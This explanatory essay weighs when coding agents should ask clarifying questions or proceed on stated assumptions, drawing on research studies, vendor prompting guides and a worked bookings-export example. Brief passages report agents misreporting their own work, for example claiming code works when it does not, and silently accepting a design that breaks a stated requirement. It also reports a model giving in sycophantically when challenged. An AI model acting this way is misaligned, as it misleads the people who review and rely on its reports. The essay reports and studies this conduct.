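Shihipar instead has Claude interview him one question at a time, starting with the questions whose answers would change the program's overall structure. Each answer can then determine the next question, but the user has to stay in the conversation. A batch of questions interrupts the user only once, though some may turn out not to matter. For larger features, Anthropic suggests having Claude write the results of an interview into a specification, then starting a new session to build from it. The specification should name the files and interfaces involved, say what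 is out of scope, and end with a check that the whole feature works.

### What to ask about the bookings export

Suppose the agent reads the meeting-room company's project before it asks anything. It finds that the website runs as two copies, already emails booking confirmations through a paid delivery service, and stores times in UTC, and that nobody has built an export before.

Those facts remove several questions. With two copies running, the agent can rule out a simple timer in the web process. It can use the existing delivery service, which already handles customers' names. It also doesn't need to ask how the company stores its bookings. If the hosting provider charges extra for a scheduled worker, the agent should ask whether the company will pay. If not, it can set one up and say so. That leaves four questions:

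1. Should the first email include bookings you have already taken?
   a) No, start with this week's (recommended)
   b) Yes, all of them
   c) Yes, from a date you choose
2. A customer books at 8:30 p.m. New York time on Sunday, January 31. Which month should that booking count towards?
   a) January, following New York time (recommended)
   b) February, following UTC
3. Will the accounts team load the file into bookkeeping software?
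   a) No, people will read it
   b) Yes, and I can send a file that the software accepts
   c) I don't know, so make a sample that I can show them
4. If a customer changes a booking after it has gone out, should it appear again in the next file?
   a) Yes, marked as changed (recommended)
   b) No

Each question describes a result that the manager can judge. "Should I backfill the new column?" is nearly the same question as the first, but few managers could answer it. The second question uses a particular booking to make the choice concrete, much as Shihipar uses mock-ups with invented data.

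The third question has no recommended answer, because the agent has no basis for guessing what software another department uses. The fourth could save the most work, because a "no" would let the agent leave the database as it is.

### When a plan looks finished

After the manager answers, the agent writes a plan that will contain many decisions it didn't ask about. Leth (2026), a software developer who uses Claude Code, argues in *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything* that people are bad at noticing these decisions. When he reviews a plan, he tends to correct its details but keep the overall shape that the model chose in the first few seconds. Considered and arbitrary choices read equally well, so he can't tell from the text which parts to question.

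Leth's example comes from his app Reckon. Claude proposed keeping the user's list of categories in the app's settings, which is the obvious place and works on one device. Leth asked what would happen with two. Settings didn't sync between devices, so the list had to move into the app's main data. The app then needed a way to mark categories as deleted without erasing them, a step to create the first categories for new users, and a record of the default category that would still work if the category was renamed. If Leth had thought of this after release, he would probably have had to move existing users' lists as well.

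Claude had not asked about syncing, and its plan gave Leth no reason to bring it up. Approving a plan like that can make matters worse, because afterwards both sides treat its premises as settled. In another part of Reckon, Leth and Claude decided three times what should happen if a user reached the last step of a form without answering a required question. The app's screens made that impossible. Claude had written a test for it, which passed every time because the test created the situation itself.

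Challenging the plan is also an unreliable remedy. Leth finds that when he objects to something Claude got right, it often gives in and even explains why his view is better. He now requires it to explain what prompted any change in its position.

A better response is to ask for a different kind of plan. Leth himself recommends asking for options and their trade-offs instead of a single solution, and telling the agent what matters most before it begins. Shihipar asks for plans that open with the decisions he is most likely to change, such as changes to stored data, new interfaces and anything users will see. The routine work goes at the bottom. For the bookings export, the top of such a plan might look like this:

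| Decision | Proposed choice | Main alternative | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the export | A scheduled worker | A timer in the web process | The site runs as two copies, so a timer would send two emails |
| How the email is sent | The existing delivery service | A new mail library | The project already uses the service |
| Which time zone sets the month | New York | UTC | The manager's answer |
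| What happens if an export fails | Try once more, then skip the week | Keep trying and alert the manager | None; the agent's guess |

The last column addresses Leth's complaint by separating choices based on evidence or an answer from those based on neither. A busy manager could skip to the bottom row and would probably object to it.

The list can still include only decisions that the agent recognised as decisions. If Claude had thought of the settings file as the place where categories go, it would not have listed an alternative. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* suggests having a second Claude review the plan as a senior engineer, which may catch some omissions. But two models from one company can have the same habits, as Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 often did in Amplifying's July test.

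### Recording decisions with their alternatives

Software teams had a format for recording decisions long before coding agents existed. An architecture decision record is a short note of a choice, the reasons for it and the alternatives. The original version has headings for context, decision, status and consequences, and a later one adds a structured comparison of the options. Teams keep these records so that the next person or agent to work on the program can find out why it is built as it is.

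Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis (2026), in *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code*, describe Sdlicit, an assistant that helps engineers write such records before implementation begins. It first turns a client's informal description into a statement of the work, then takes the engineer through the main decision records field by field, while a questioning component challenges the engineer's assumptions. It waits for the engineer to approve the direction before writing detailed requirements and scenarios that can serve as tests. Its designers hold that engineers should make, or at least confirm, the architectural decisions, and should have to state and defend their intent.

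Sdlicit took about 32 minutes to produce its documents for a test project, a time-tracking application, compared with about one minute for a single prompt. Neither figure includes time for a person to answer questions, because Krijgsman and colleagues switched off the questioning component in all their experiments.

One of those experiments nevertheless shows that an agent with nobody to ask can make a defensible choice every time and still often differ from the people responsible for the project. The researchers took ten decisions recorded by the developers of Microsoft's Semantic Kernel and gave Sdlicit only the original description of each problem. A language model judged that four of Sdlicit's decisions matched the developers' and that the other six were different but justifiable. The experiment covered only ten hand-picked cases, and Sdlicit ran on a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, so a stronger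 model might match the developers more often.

The alternatives Sdlicit listed were further from the developers' own, overlapping partly in two cases and diverging in eight. A manager who chooses from an agent's list may therefore never see the option that colleagues would have argued for. An engineer who fills in the record with Sdlicit can add the missing option, but Krijgsman and colleagues have not yet studied whether engineers do.

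## The case for proceeding on stated assumptions

An agent can build the export, produce a sample file from last week's bookings, and attach a short note of its assumptions. The manager can then correct the sample instead of answering questions or choosing from a list of options.

Often users will have little to correct. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, a language model gave 87.5% of the sessions a success rating of 50 or above. The 50 lowest-rated sessions scored between 2 and 15. Because the ratings cover whole sessions, including any corrections users made along the way, they are better evidence that users eventually get what they want than that agents' initial guesses are good.

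*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tests guessing more directly. The researchers wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left some of them out of the prompts, and checked whether the models met them anyway. The models often did, but inconsistently, and their guesses were more likely to get worse when a model was updated. Putting every requirement into one prompt didn't solve the problem, because the models had trouble following such long instructions.

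Wrong guesses are also usually easy to fix. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to the agent's work. In 90.5% of them, the result was extra work or lost trust, not irreversible damage. In one, a developer wanted links from page to page, but the agent built a single page that kept loading as the user scrolled. The 90.5% figure may be too favourable, because the study could count only mistakes that developers noticed and mentioned. The language model that classified the episodes also agreed with human experts about severity only 64% of the time.

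A working program can also reveal preferences that a question would miss. Tang and colleagues note that developers often change direction when they see what the agent produces. The manager, for example, may have no opinion about cancelled bookings until one appears in the file with a price beside it. Wu also notes that clarifying questions concern what might matter, whereas a list of assumptions covers what the model decided.

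*Plan Mode Is A Trap* (2026) describes a job interview in which 10 to 15 candidates built a small web app with any AI tools they liked. Candidates who planned longer had longer and more complicated implementations. The interviewer doesn't know why, and people who found the task difficult may have planned more.

Waiting for an answer can also delay the work. Suppose the manager types the request at 5 p.m. on Friday and goes home. If the agent asks a question at 5:05 and waits, it will have built nothing by Monday morning. If it makes reasonable assumptions instead, it could finish by 5:30.

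### OpenAI's advice on assumptions

OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for coding, includes a full set of starting instructions for an agent. Under these instructions, an agent that lacks details should make reasonable assumptions and complete a working version of the feature, and "do not end your turn with clarifications unless truly blocked". They also require every run to finish either with a concrete edit or with an explicit obstacle and a targeted question.

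These instructions ask for a clear explanation of the outcome, but they require the agent to list its assumptions only when it is reviewing code. An agent could follow them exactly and still choose the export's time zone without mentioning it. OpenAI says it optimised the prompt on internal evaluations, partly for "bias for action", and concedes that "in actual usage more clarification may be desirable". Often nobody is available to answer questions during automated evaluations, so an agent tuned on them may gain little from asking.

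According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than its predecessors to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, so it may stop when the user expects it to continue. OpenAI suggests several prompts to counter this. One tells the agent to do all the work it is already authorised to do before it asks, so that the user is "approving a concrete, reviewable result". For example, the agent would finish a website and then ask for approval to publish it.

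OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* adds the requirement to disclose. Its suggested prompt reads, "Make reasonable, reversible assumptions to carry work forward and state them". The agent should stop to clarify only in these cases:

- the scope of the task has changed significantly
- something concrete is blocking the work
- the user needs to resolve a decision
- the next action is irreversible or destructive

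The exception for decisions the user needs to resolve is sensible, but the agent still has to work out which decisions those are. OpenAI suggests these prompts to developers, so they show what the company wants from its models, but they don't show how reliably the models comply.

OpenAI doesn't recommend proceeding on assumptions for every task. It advises people to use plan mode for ambiguous work, and it lists failing to plan complex, multi-step tasks as a common mistake among new Codex users. The guidance may differ partly because it is written for different audiences. The prompting guides are for developers whose applications may leave an agent running for hours, while the planning advice is for people who use Codex themselves and can answer its questions.

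### Asking without stopping

An agent doesn't always have to choose between asking and continuing. It can send an asynchronous question, which the principal answers while the agent does other work. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes how a developer can add such questions to an application that uses GPT-6 Astra or a later model:

1. The developer defines a question tool and marks it as asynchronous.
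2. The model calls the tool with a question and a label that identifies it.
3. The application shows the user the question, and the model continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer.
4. If the model reaches a step that does depend on it, the model calls a second tool to wait.
5. The application passes on the answer. If the user dismisses the question or the time runs out, the application reports that there was no answer, and the model decides how to proceed.

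Codex has its own version for terminal users. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026), written outside OpenAI, describes a queue of questions that users can answer or skip. Each new question shows a countdown that disappears when the user opens the question or starts typing.

If nobody answers an asynchronous question, the agent can make the choice itself, state it as an assumption, and report that it asked. While it waits, it has to judge correctly which work doesn't depend on the answer. For the bookings export, it can set up the email before it hears what the file should contain, but it can do much less of the database work before it knows whether changed bookings should appear again.

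### Nadeem's case against plans

In *Plan mode is dead*, Nadeem (2026) argues that written plans have become less useful even for people who care about design decisions. Nadeem had believed the opposite and built Nuanced, a desktop coding app, around planning. Before any coding began, users discussed a feature with the app, which identified ambiguities and decisions that needed their input and produced a lasting specification.

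In Nadeem's account, plans gave the agent precise enough instructions and helped people understand what they were building. Better models have made the instructions less necessary, since an agent can explore a project and make reasonable assumptions by itself. It doesn't need to ask the user about decisions it can make reliably. But human understanding matters more than before, because agents now change software faster than people can inspect the changes.

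Nadeem thinks plan modes are a poor way to provide that understanding. Nuanced's early users had little interest in its long, AI-written specifications, and Nadeem also struggled to stay focused while reading them. The team added a guided tour of the important parts, but that put even more text on the screen. The process also forced people to finish thinking before building anything, even though a first attempt often teaches them something that changes their minds.

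Nuanced is only one product, and it's unclear how much of its failure was due to better models and how much to a tiring design. But people do seem willing to give up understanding for convenience. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compares a coding agent with a chatbot. Users found the agent more helpful and easier to use, and they preferred it even though they recognised that they understood less of the work.

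This supports building early, but a manager who won't read an AI-written specification may not read an AI-written list of assumptions either. Nadeem built Nuanced partly because agents were turning incorrect assumptions into code, where they could spread through several files and easily be missed. A short note next to a working export might get more attention than a long specification, though none of this evidence tests that.

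### How AssumptionMiner lists and changes assumptions

Wu's AssumptionMiner makes the list part of the programming tool. It works in five steps:

1. A language model writes code from the request.
2. A model reads the request and the code together and lists every decision that the request didn't require. For each one, it gives a reason, at least one realistic alternative, and a rating of how serious the decision is.
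3. The system links each assumption to the code that carries it out. It searches for words from the assumption and its alternatives, then narrows the result to the smallest block of code that contains the matches.
4. The developer sees the assumptions as coloured cards beside the code, and can confirm one, rewrite it or choose an alternative.
5. If the developer changes an assumption, a model rewrites only the linked code, with five lines of context on either side.

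In Wu's main example, a developer asks for a login system, and the model protects the passwords with MD5, an obsolete method that attackers can break. The developer sees this choice on a card and picks the stronger bcrypt instead. AssumptionMiner then rewrites only the password-hashing function.

Wu tested the system on the 180 small tasks and 676 assumptions described earlier. To score well, it had to find the assumptions on the reference list (recall) without adding others (precision). The F1 score combines the two:

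F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best combination of open models had a precision of 0.810 and a recall of 0.823, for an F1 of 0.816. A method that read only code comments scored 0.225. GPT-4o reached 0.884, but it had written the reference list, so Wu gives that result less weight.

The 0.816 score is based on a lenient standard, because an assumption counted as found if the system listed one of the same category, such as error handling or data format. When the description also had to match the particular decision, the score fell to 0.66. The combined version also keeps at most one assumption per category, so it could report only one of the two error-handling decisions in Wu's function for finding two numbers with a given sum: what to do if several pairs fit, and what to return if none does.

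Wu then changed one assumption in each program and compared AssumptionMiner with simpler ways of revising the code. "Amount changed" is the number of characters a method added, removed or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version.

| How GPT-4o revised the program | Revised programs with valid syntax | Amount changed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote only the linked code (AssumptionMiner) | 83.3% | 0.244 | 2.4 seconds |
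| Edited the existing code with all of it in view | 100% | 0.306 | 1.5 seconds |
| Generated the whole function again | 100% | 0.549 | 1.6 seconds |
| Started again from a rewritten request | 100% | 0.574 | 1.8 seconds |

AssumptionMiner made the smallest changes, but it left one program in six unable to run. Most of these failures were cascading edits, where changing one decision breaks code that belongs to another. In the login system, the code that rejects a wrong password depended on the old MD5 step. The switch to bcrypt broke that code, but AssumptionMiner didn't update it because the developer had changed only the assumption about storage. Wu suggests rechecking all the links after each change, but has not tested this.

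Valid syntax is also a low standard, and Wu did not check whether the revised programs did what the developer had asked. For these short functions, letting the model edit with all the code in view looks like the better choice. AssumptionMiner's advantage is that developers can trace each edit to a decision, but Wu has not yet studied whether this helps them make better decisions.

The tasks also provide little evidence about the assumptions that are hardest to reverse. Only eight of the 676 assumptions concerned stored data, and five concerned security. All 13 came from the 30 tasks that Wu wrote rather than the 150 taken from standard benchmarks. The two strongest open models scored between 0.50 and 0.67 on these two categories, even by the generous measure.

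### Choices the agent doesn't report

A principal can't correct an assumption that is missing from the list. Some omissions are easy to detect. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a future study, defines the completeness of an agent's report on new libraries as follows:

coverage = libraries both used and reported / libraries used

The researchers predict, but have not yet tested, that coverage will stay below 1 even when a project file tells the agent to list every new library. A company could close that gap without relying on the agent by using a script to find the libraries in the code, but no such script can list every decision like the one about which time zone the accounts team uses.

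An agent may also leave out a choice because it has persuaded itself that the choice is fine. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent adding a feature to a data conversion library. Users had to be able to retry fields that failed to convert without disturbing the ones that had worked. The agent considered a design that allowed this, then chose another that could overwrite the good fields. In its reasoning, it called the second design "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". It built that design and failed two of the 69 tests.

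Wang and Zhang found a way to get agents to reveal such choices before coding. In a message that appears to come from the people who wrote the task and may revise it, they ask the agent where it has decided to handle a requirement differently, and why. They then tell the agent that the task will not change, and have it check each choice against the description.

In one run with GPT-5.6-Luna, this raised the share of the 113 tasks that the agent solved from 43.4% to 49.6%. When the researchers asked the same question without giving the agent the role of adviser to the task's authors, the share stayed at 43.4%. They explain that an agent working as a developer sees no reason to report a choice it has accepted.

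The difference between the two ways of asking is seven tasks, and Wang and Zhang inferred it from test results rather than by counting what the agent left out. These choices also broke requirements the task had stated. When a decision is unstated, the agent has even less reason to think it has something to report. For the bookings export, "What would you ask the manager to add to this request?" may therefore produce a better list than "What did you assume?"

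Even a complete list has to be accurate. Tang and colleagues found that the agent had misreported its own work in 22.6% of the episodes where developers objected, for example by saying something worked when it did not.

### How late a correction can come

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured what happens when missing information arrives late. They removed one piece of information from each task, then supplied it after the agent had completed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. The figures below show the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded when the missing piece was the task's goal.

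| When the agent learned the goal | Short tasks using online tools | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 86% |
| After 30% | 50% | 81% |
| After 50% | 44% | 67% |
| After 70% | 39% | 81% |
| After 90% | 39% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 46% |

In the short tasks, the information was useless by the time the agent had done 70% of the work. In the software repairs, it still helped considerably at 90%, although the agent wasted about ten actions instead of one. The software figures come from only 21 combinations of model and task, which probably explains why they don't fall steadily.

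Gulati and colleagues had expected the value of an answer to shrink as work came to depend on it:

value now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work so far that depends on the answer)

The formula assumes that the agent can't undo its actions, which is a poor fit for editing files because the agent can edit them again. For ordinary code, this experiment therefore supports proceeding on assumptions, provided that somebody corrects the wrong ones before the agent finishes.

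Corrections become less likely once the principal has moved on to the next request. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents sequences of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last. The agents received no feedback, and each request began a new conversation. A request was about twice as likely to fail if the existing code contained a mistake. The agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of test failures, depending on the model.

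When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents that a request had failed and gave them one chance to repair it, the share of sequences completed rose from 51% to 59%. Hidden tests detected these mistakes, but a wrong assumption may pass every test, in which case the agent would be told of it only if a person read its note and objected. The note also has to be available after the conversation ends. If the agent records the export's time zone only in its closing message, an agent that starts a new conversation next month won't see it.

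### Two assumptions in the bookings export

Suppose the agent that received the request on Friday finishes at 5:30 and schedules the first email for 7 a.m. on Monday. It leaves the manager a note with these two assumptions:

- If an email fails to send, the program will try once more and then skip that week.
- The file includes every column in the bookings table.

The manager reads the note at 9 a.m. on Monday and disagrees with both.

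The first is easy to correct. The manager wants the program to keep trying and send an alert, so the agent changes a few lines. Even if the manager had missed the note and a file had failed to arrive three weeks later, the bookings would still be in the database. The agent could produce the missing file, and the accounts team would get its figures a few days late.

The manager needs to check the second assumption sooner than that. One column contains customers' notes about their meetings, and one customer has written "interviews to replace our finance director". The accounts address also forwards to an outside bookkeeping firm. The agent needs only a minute to remove the column from the next file, and the manager can ask everyone to delete the first one, but people may already have read it. The agent stated its assumption accurately, but the manager read it two hours too late, at the start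 of the working day.

Under OpenAI's GPT-6.2 prompt, the agent would stop before an irreversible action, but it would have to recognise that sending a routine email is irreversible. If it did, it could build the whole export on Friday, attach the exported file to its note to the manager, and hold the first email until the manager approved it. On Monday the manager would see the customers' notes in the file and tell the agent to remove them. The accounts team would get its email a few hours late, and the manager would have answered one question instead of four.

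## The case for asking only when the answer is worth the interruption

The question about the exported file was worth the manager's time because nobody could have recalled the email once it was sent. A question about the file's name would have been worth almost nothing. Advice to ask first, or to proceed on assumptions, usually includes exceptions for cases like these, but the agent still has to recognise them. Another approach is to estimate what each answer is worth and weigh that against the interruption.

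The rule comes from decision theory, where Raiffa and Schlaifer set out the underlying idea in 1961. An agent should ask a question if:

expected result of the best choice after hearing the answer − expected result of the best choice now > cost of asking

The left-hand side is the value of information. It is an "expected" value because the agent doesn't know which answer it will hear. The agent works out what it would do after each possible answer and averages the results, giving more weight to likelier answers.

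### The export's time zone in minutes

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the accounts team's months follow New York time and a 30% chance that they follow UTC. If it picks the wrong one, people at the company will spend 180 minutes correcting the totals. A question takes 5 minutes of the manager's time. The numbers are invented, but they show how the rule works:

- If the agent guesses New York, it loses 0.3 × 180 = 54 minutes on average.
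- If it asks and the manager answers correctly, it loses 5 minutes.

Asking saves 49 minutes on average, so the agent should ask.

The manager might not know how the accounts team closes its books. If the manager answers wrongly 10% of the time, asking loses 5 + 0.1 × 180 = 23 minutes, which is still much better than guessing. *Beyond expected values* (2023), which applies the same theory to environmental decisions, distinguishes the value of perfect information from the value of imperfect information. Before subtracting the time lost by asking, a perfect answer would save 54 minutes here and the manager's fallible answer would save 36. The perfect figure is an upper limit, so the agent can check it first. If asking would lose more time than a perfect answer would save, the agent can drop the question without estimating how reliable the person is.

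An answer that might be wrong can also be worth nothing. If the manager were wrong 30% of the time, whichever zone was correct, their answer would be no more reliable than the agent's own guess.

Now suppose the project has two installed libraries that can write the file. The agent has no idea which one the company prefers, and switching later would take 2 minutes. Guessing loses 0.5 × 2 = 1 minute on average, while asking loses 5 minutes, so the agent should pick one and carry on.

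The agent is less sure about the library than about the time zone. If it were told to ask whenever it was less than 60% sure, it would ask about the library and guess the time zone, and both decisions would be wrong.

### How likely a mistake has to be

When the person's answer is reliable, the rule becomes simpler. The agent should ask if:

chance that its best guess is wrong > cost of the question / cost of a wrong choice

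For a question that costs 5 minutes, the break-even points are:

| Cost of a wrong choice | Ask if the chance of being wrong is above |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Never worth asking |
| 10 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 17% |
| 60 minutes | 8% |
| 180 minutes | 2.8% |
| 480 minutes, a working day | 1% |

With two options, the best guess is wrong at most half the time, so a five-minute question about a two-way choice isn't worth asking unless a mistake would waste more than 10 minutes. At the other end of the table, the agent should choose the time zone without asking only if it is over 97% sure. The harm from an irreversible mistake, such as emailing private notes to an outside firm, may be hard to express in minutes, but any large figure makes the break-even point very low.

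The agent often needs only rough numbers. If it has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, the time-zone question is worth asking whether a mistake wastes 180 minutes or 20. The estimates matter more when asking and guessing would turn out about equally well, but choosing wrongly between them then does less harm.

### Facts that leave the decision unchanged

Under this rule, an answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. If the agent would build the same export for 50 bookings a week as for 500, it has no reason to ask how many the company takes, even if it doesn't know.

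*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise the difference. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. A simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the request and the records, but answers only specific questions, so the agent can't learn them all by asking "any other constraints?"

For each hidden fact, optimisation software calculates how badly the safest plan could turn out if the agent doesn't know whether the fact is true. If a single plan is best either way, the fact scores zero, so the score identifies facts that can't affect the decision. It isn't exactly the value of information, because it reflects the worst case instead of weighing each case by its probability.

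In one task, an agent has to choose a blend of ingredients for candy, but the recorded prices are out of date. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend. The owner would care about that price, but the agent doesn't need it to choose the blend. Correcting the price of maltose does change the best blend, so the maltose price is worth asking about.

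The researchers also paired many of the useful facts with "twins" that sound equally important but don't affect the plan. In a task with two vehicles, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline affects the plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't because the best plan already meets it.

The three models that asked questions regularly learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. On the larger tasks, they were no more likely to learn the useful facts than the twins. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model, asked an average of 11.2 questions on most of those tasks but learned only 37% of the facts it needed.

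When the researchers gave GPT-6.1 Sol every hidden fact at the start, its average loss was 0.03, on a scale where 0 is the best possible plan and 1 is a plan that can't be carried out. When it had to ask for them, the loss on its first plan rose to 0.60. These were not coding tasks, but the results suggest that a model can be good at solving a problem and still be poor at working out what it needs to know.

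### Calculating the value of a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had models apply the rule explicitly. At each turn, the agent follows these steps:

1. It lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It considers a few questions that have a fixed set of possible answers.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and how its probabilities would change after hearing it.
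4. It calculates how much its best choice would improve on average, then subtracts the cost of the question.
5. It asks the question with the highest positive total. If no total is positive, it acts.

The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four areas, none of them coding: guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient, choosing a flight and shopping online. They compared it with agents that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when to stop, or kept asking until their confidence reached a threshold. The method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

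Two games show why confidence alone is a poor guide to when to stop asking. A correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10, while each question subtracted 0.05. In the animal game, the method stopped after eight questions, at only 55% confidence, and guessed correctly. An agent told to reach 90% confidence went on to a seventeenth question and gave the same answer. In the medical game, the 90% agent stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis, while the method asked four more and got it right. Dong and colleagues chose these games as illustrations, so the results don't show how often such differences occur.

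The method did less well when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the animal and medical games, it scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 and the best alternative 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent that accurately estimates what its questions are worth shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, because it can always choose not to ask. Gemini must have overestimated the worth of some of its questions.

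A coding agent faces many open choices at once and has to estimate the value of asking about each. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar problem more manageable for agents that use software tools. A tool call is like a form with named blanks, such as a recipient and a date. The agent estimates what it would gain by learning what goes in each blank, and a penalty discourages it from asking about the same one again. The paper also separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's predictions. That distinction matters for coding too, because a manager can say which time zone to use but can't help an agent that is unsure how to write the conversion.

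### When the principal can correct the result

The calculations so far assume that the principal corrects nothing until the full cost of a mistake has been incurred. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, also count what an agent can learn by acting and letting the user object. Their method simulates the user's answers to possible questions and the user's corrections to a possible action, then compares two totals:

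- the expected result after an answer, minus the cost of the question and the answer
- the expected result of acting now, plus what a correction would add, minus the cost of the action and the correction

This connects the case for asking with the case for stated assumptions. Suppose the agent attaches a sample file to its note, and the manager would always notice a wrong time zone and need 10 minutes to have it fixed. Guessing then loses only 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes, so it beats a five-minute question. But if the manager would overlook one mistake in five, and each of those cost the full 180 minutes, guessing would lose:

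0.3 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 180) = 13.2 minutes

With these numbers, guessing is the better policy only if the manager catches more than about 96% of mistakes. The argument for letting people correct the work afterwards therefore depends heavily on how closely they check it.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method on ambiguous factual questions and on household tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk". In the household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences while asking roughly a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask about them, which satisfied 44%.

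For the factual questions, the researchers compared the method with a version that tried only to reduce its uncertainty about what the user meant. When users could correct the answers, the original method running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.57 for correctness, with an average of 3.6 questions and corrections. The alternative scored 0.58 but needed 6.9. Even an agent that was shown the right answer and put it in its own words scored only about 0.62, so the scores had little room to differ, and the reduction in questions and corrections is the more important result.

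Increasing a model's reasoning effort didn't have the same effect. With ordinary prompting, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at settings above "low", and its answers didn't consistently improve. The researchers think it used the extra reasoning to try to improve its answer instead of considering whether it needed more information. Language models played all the users in these experiments, so their corrections may be more reliable than a busy manager's.

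### Comparing programs written under different answers

Code offers a more direct way to find out whether an answer matters, because an agent can write the alternative programs and run them. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, introduced a version of this test:

1. A model writes some test inputs for the request, and simple edits turn them into many more.
2. The model writes several programs from the same request.
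3. The system runs every program on the same inputs.
4. If all the outputs match, the system returns one of the programs. If they differ, the model compares programs that behave differently and writes questions about the ambiguity.

Given the request "Write a function to sort a list of elements", some programs might sort in ascending order and others in descending order. Because their outputs differ, the agent would ask which order the user wants.

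The test flagged 140 of 427 short Python problems, and ten people answered an average of 2.85 questions about each. With their answers, GPT-4's success rate rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. That probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because the participants could see test cases with the expected outputs, which the manager of the meeting-room company doesn't have.

ClarifyGPT can also ask a needless question when the programs' outputs differ only because one has a bug. It can miss a useful question when the model makes the same assumption in every program. If every program uses the date function's default time zone, their outputs will match and ClarifyGPT won't ask the manager which time zone to use. Models can be this consistent, as when Claude Opus 4.6 chose the database library Drizzle every time in Amplifying's test.

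*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from possible questions instead of from differences between programs' outputs. For each question, a model writes two plausible answers. The system then discards questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs per answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.

An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for an answer produce it, so one program's bug is less likely to affect the result. The system keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input. It then chooses which of the remaining questions to ask, taking earlier answers into account. For the export, it would write three programs that use New York time and three that use UTC. The two sets would produce different outputs for the January 31 booking, provided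 the test inputs included a booking close to midnight.

The researchers tested CONTRA on 419 underspecified programming tasks and 80 complete ones. The benchmark comes with a list of the key questions for each underspecified task, and every method could ask up to five questions. One alternative, Ask-or-Assume, uses a second agent to review whether to ask. The averages for four models were:

| Method | Questions asked that were on the list | Listed questions that it asked | F1 |
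|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

CONTRA asked more of the key questions than ClarifyGPT and far fewer others, but it still missed about 62% of the key ones. The program test discards some useful questions. Fang and colleagues point out that failing to find a difference between programs doesn't prove that they always behave alike. Removing the test with GPT-5-mini raised the share of key questions asked from 34.6% to 38.9%, but it also let through more of the other questions.

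The better questions made little difference to the finished code. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA asked 36.7% of the key questions, compared with 15.1% for direct prompting, but the share of programs that passed the tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. The model may already have guessed many of the answers correctly, or it may have failed to follow the answers it received. If it had guessed correctly, the answers would have had little value under the rule, even though different answers would have changed the program.

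CONTRA covers only part of the rule because it checks whether two answers produce different programs but doesn't estimate how likely each answer is or how serious a mistake would be. A question about column order could pass as easily as one about the time zone. CONTRA can also discard questions about important differences that don't appear in a program's output, such as whether a mail service charges a fee.

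Fang and colleagues also built a Claude Code plugin that applies these ideas after the agent has finished. It reviews the request and the changed code, then lists decisions for the developer to check. In 40 small tasks from real projects, it listed 262 decisions, 116 of which came from this independent review and were missing from the agent's own account. When a choice remains open, the plugin can write an alternative version and a test that distinguishes the two. In one demonstration, the coding cost $0.47, and the report and extra test brought the total to $0.70. The developer reads the list when convenient, so the plugin avoids an interruption but relies on the developer to notice and correct mistakes.

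### Training a model to write better questions

Calculating the value of every question takes many calls to a model. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead trained a small model to write questions that tend to be useful. They first removed different kinds of information from real reports of software problems and recorded which omissions most affected a coding agent's success. Error messages and other details of the failure were most strongly associated with success, followed by details of how to implement the fix. This ranking is tentative because the uncertainty ranges overlap.

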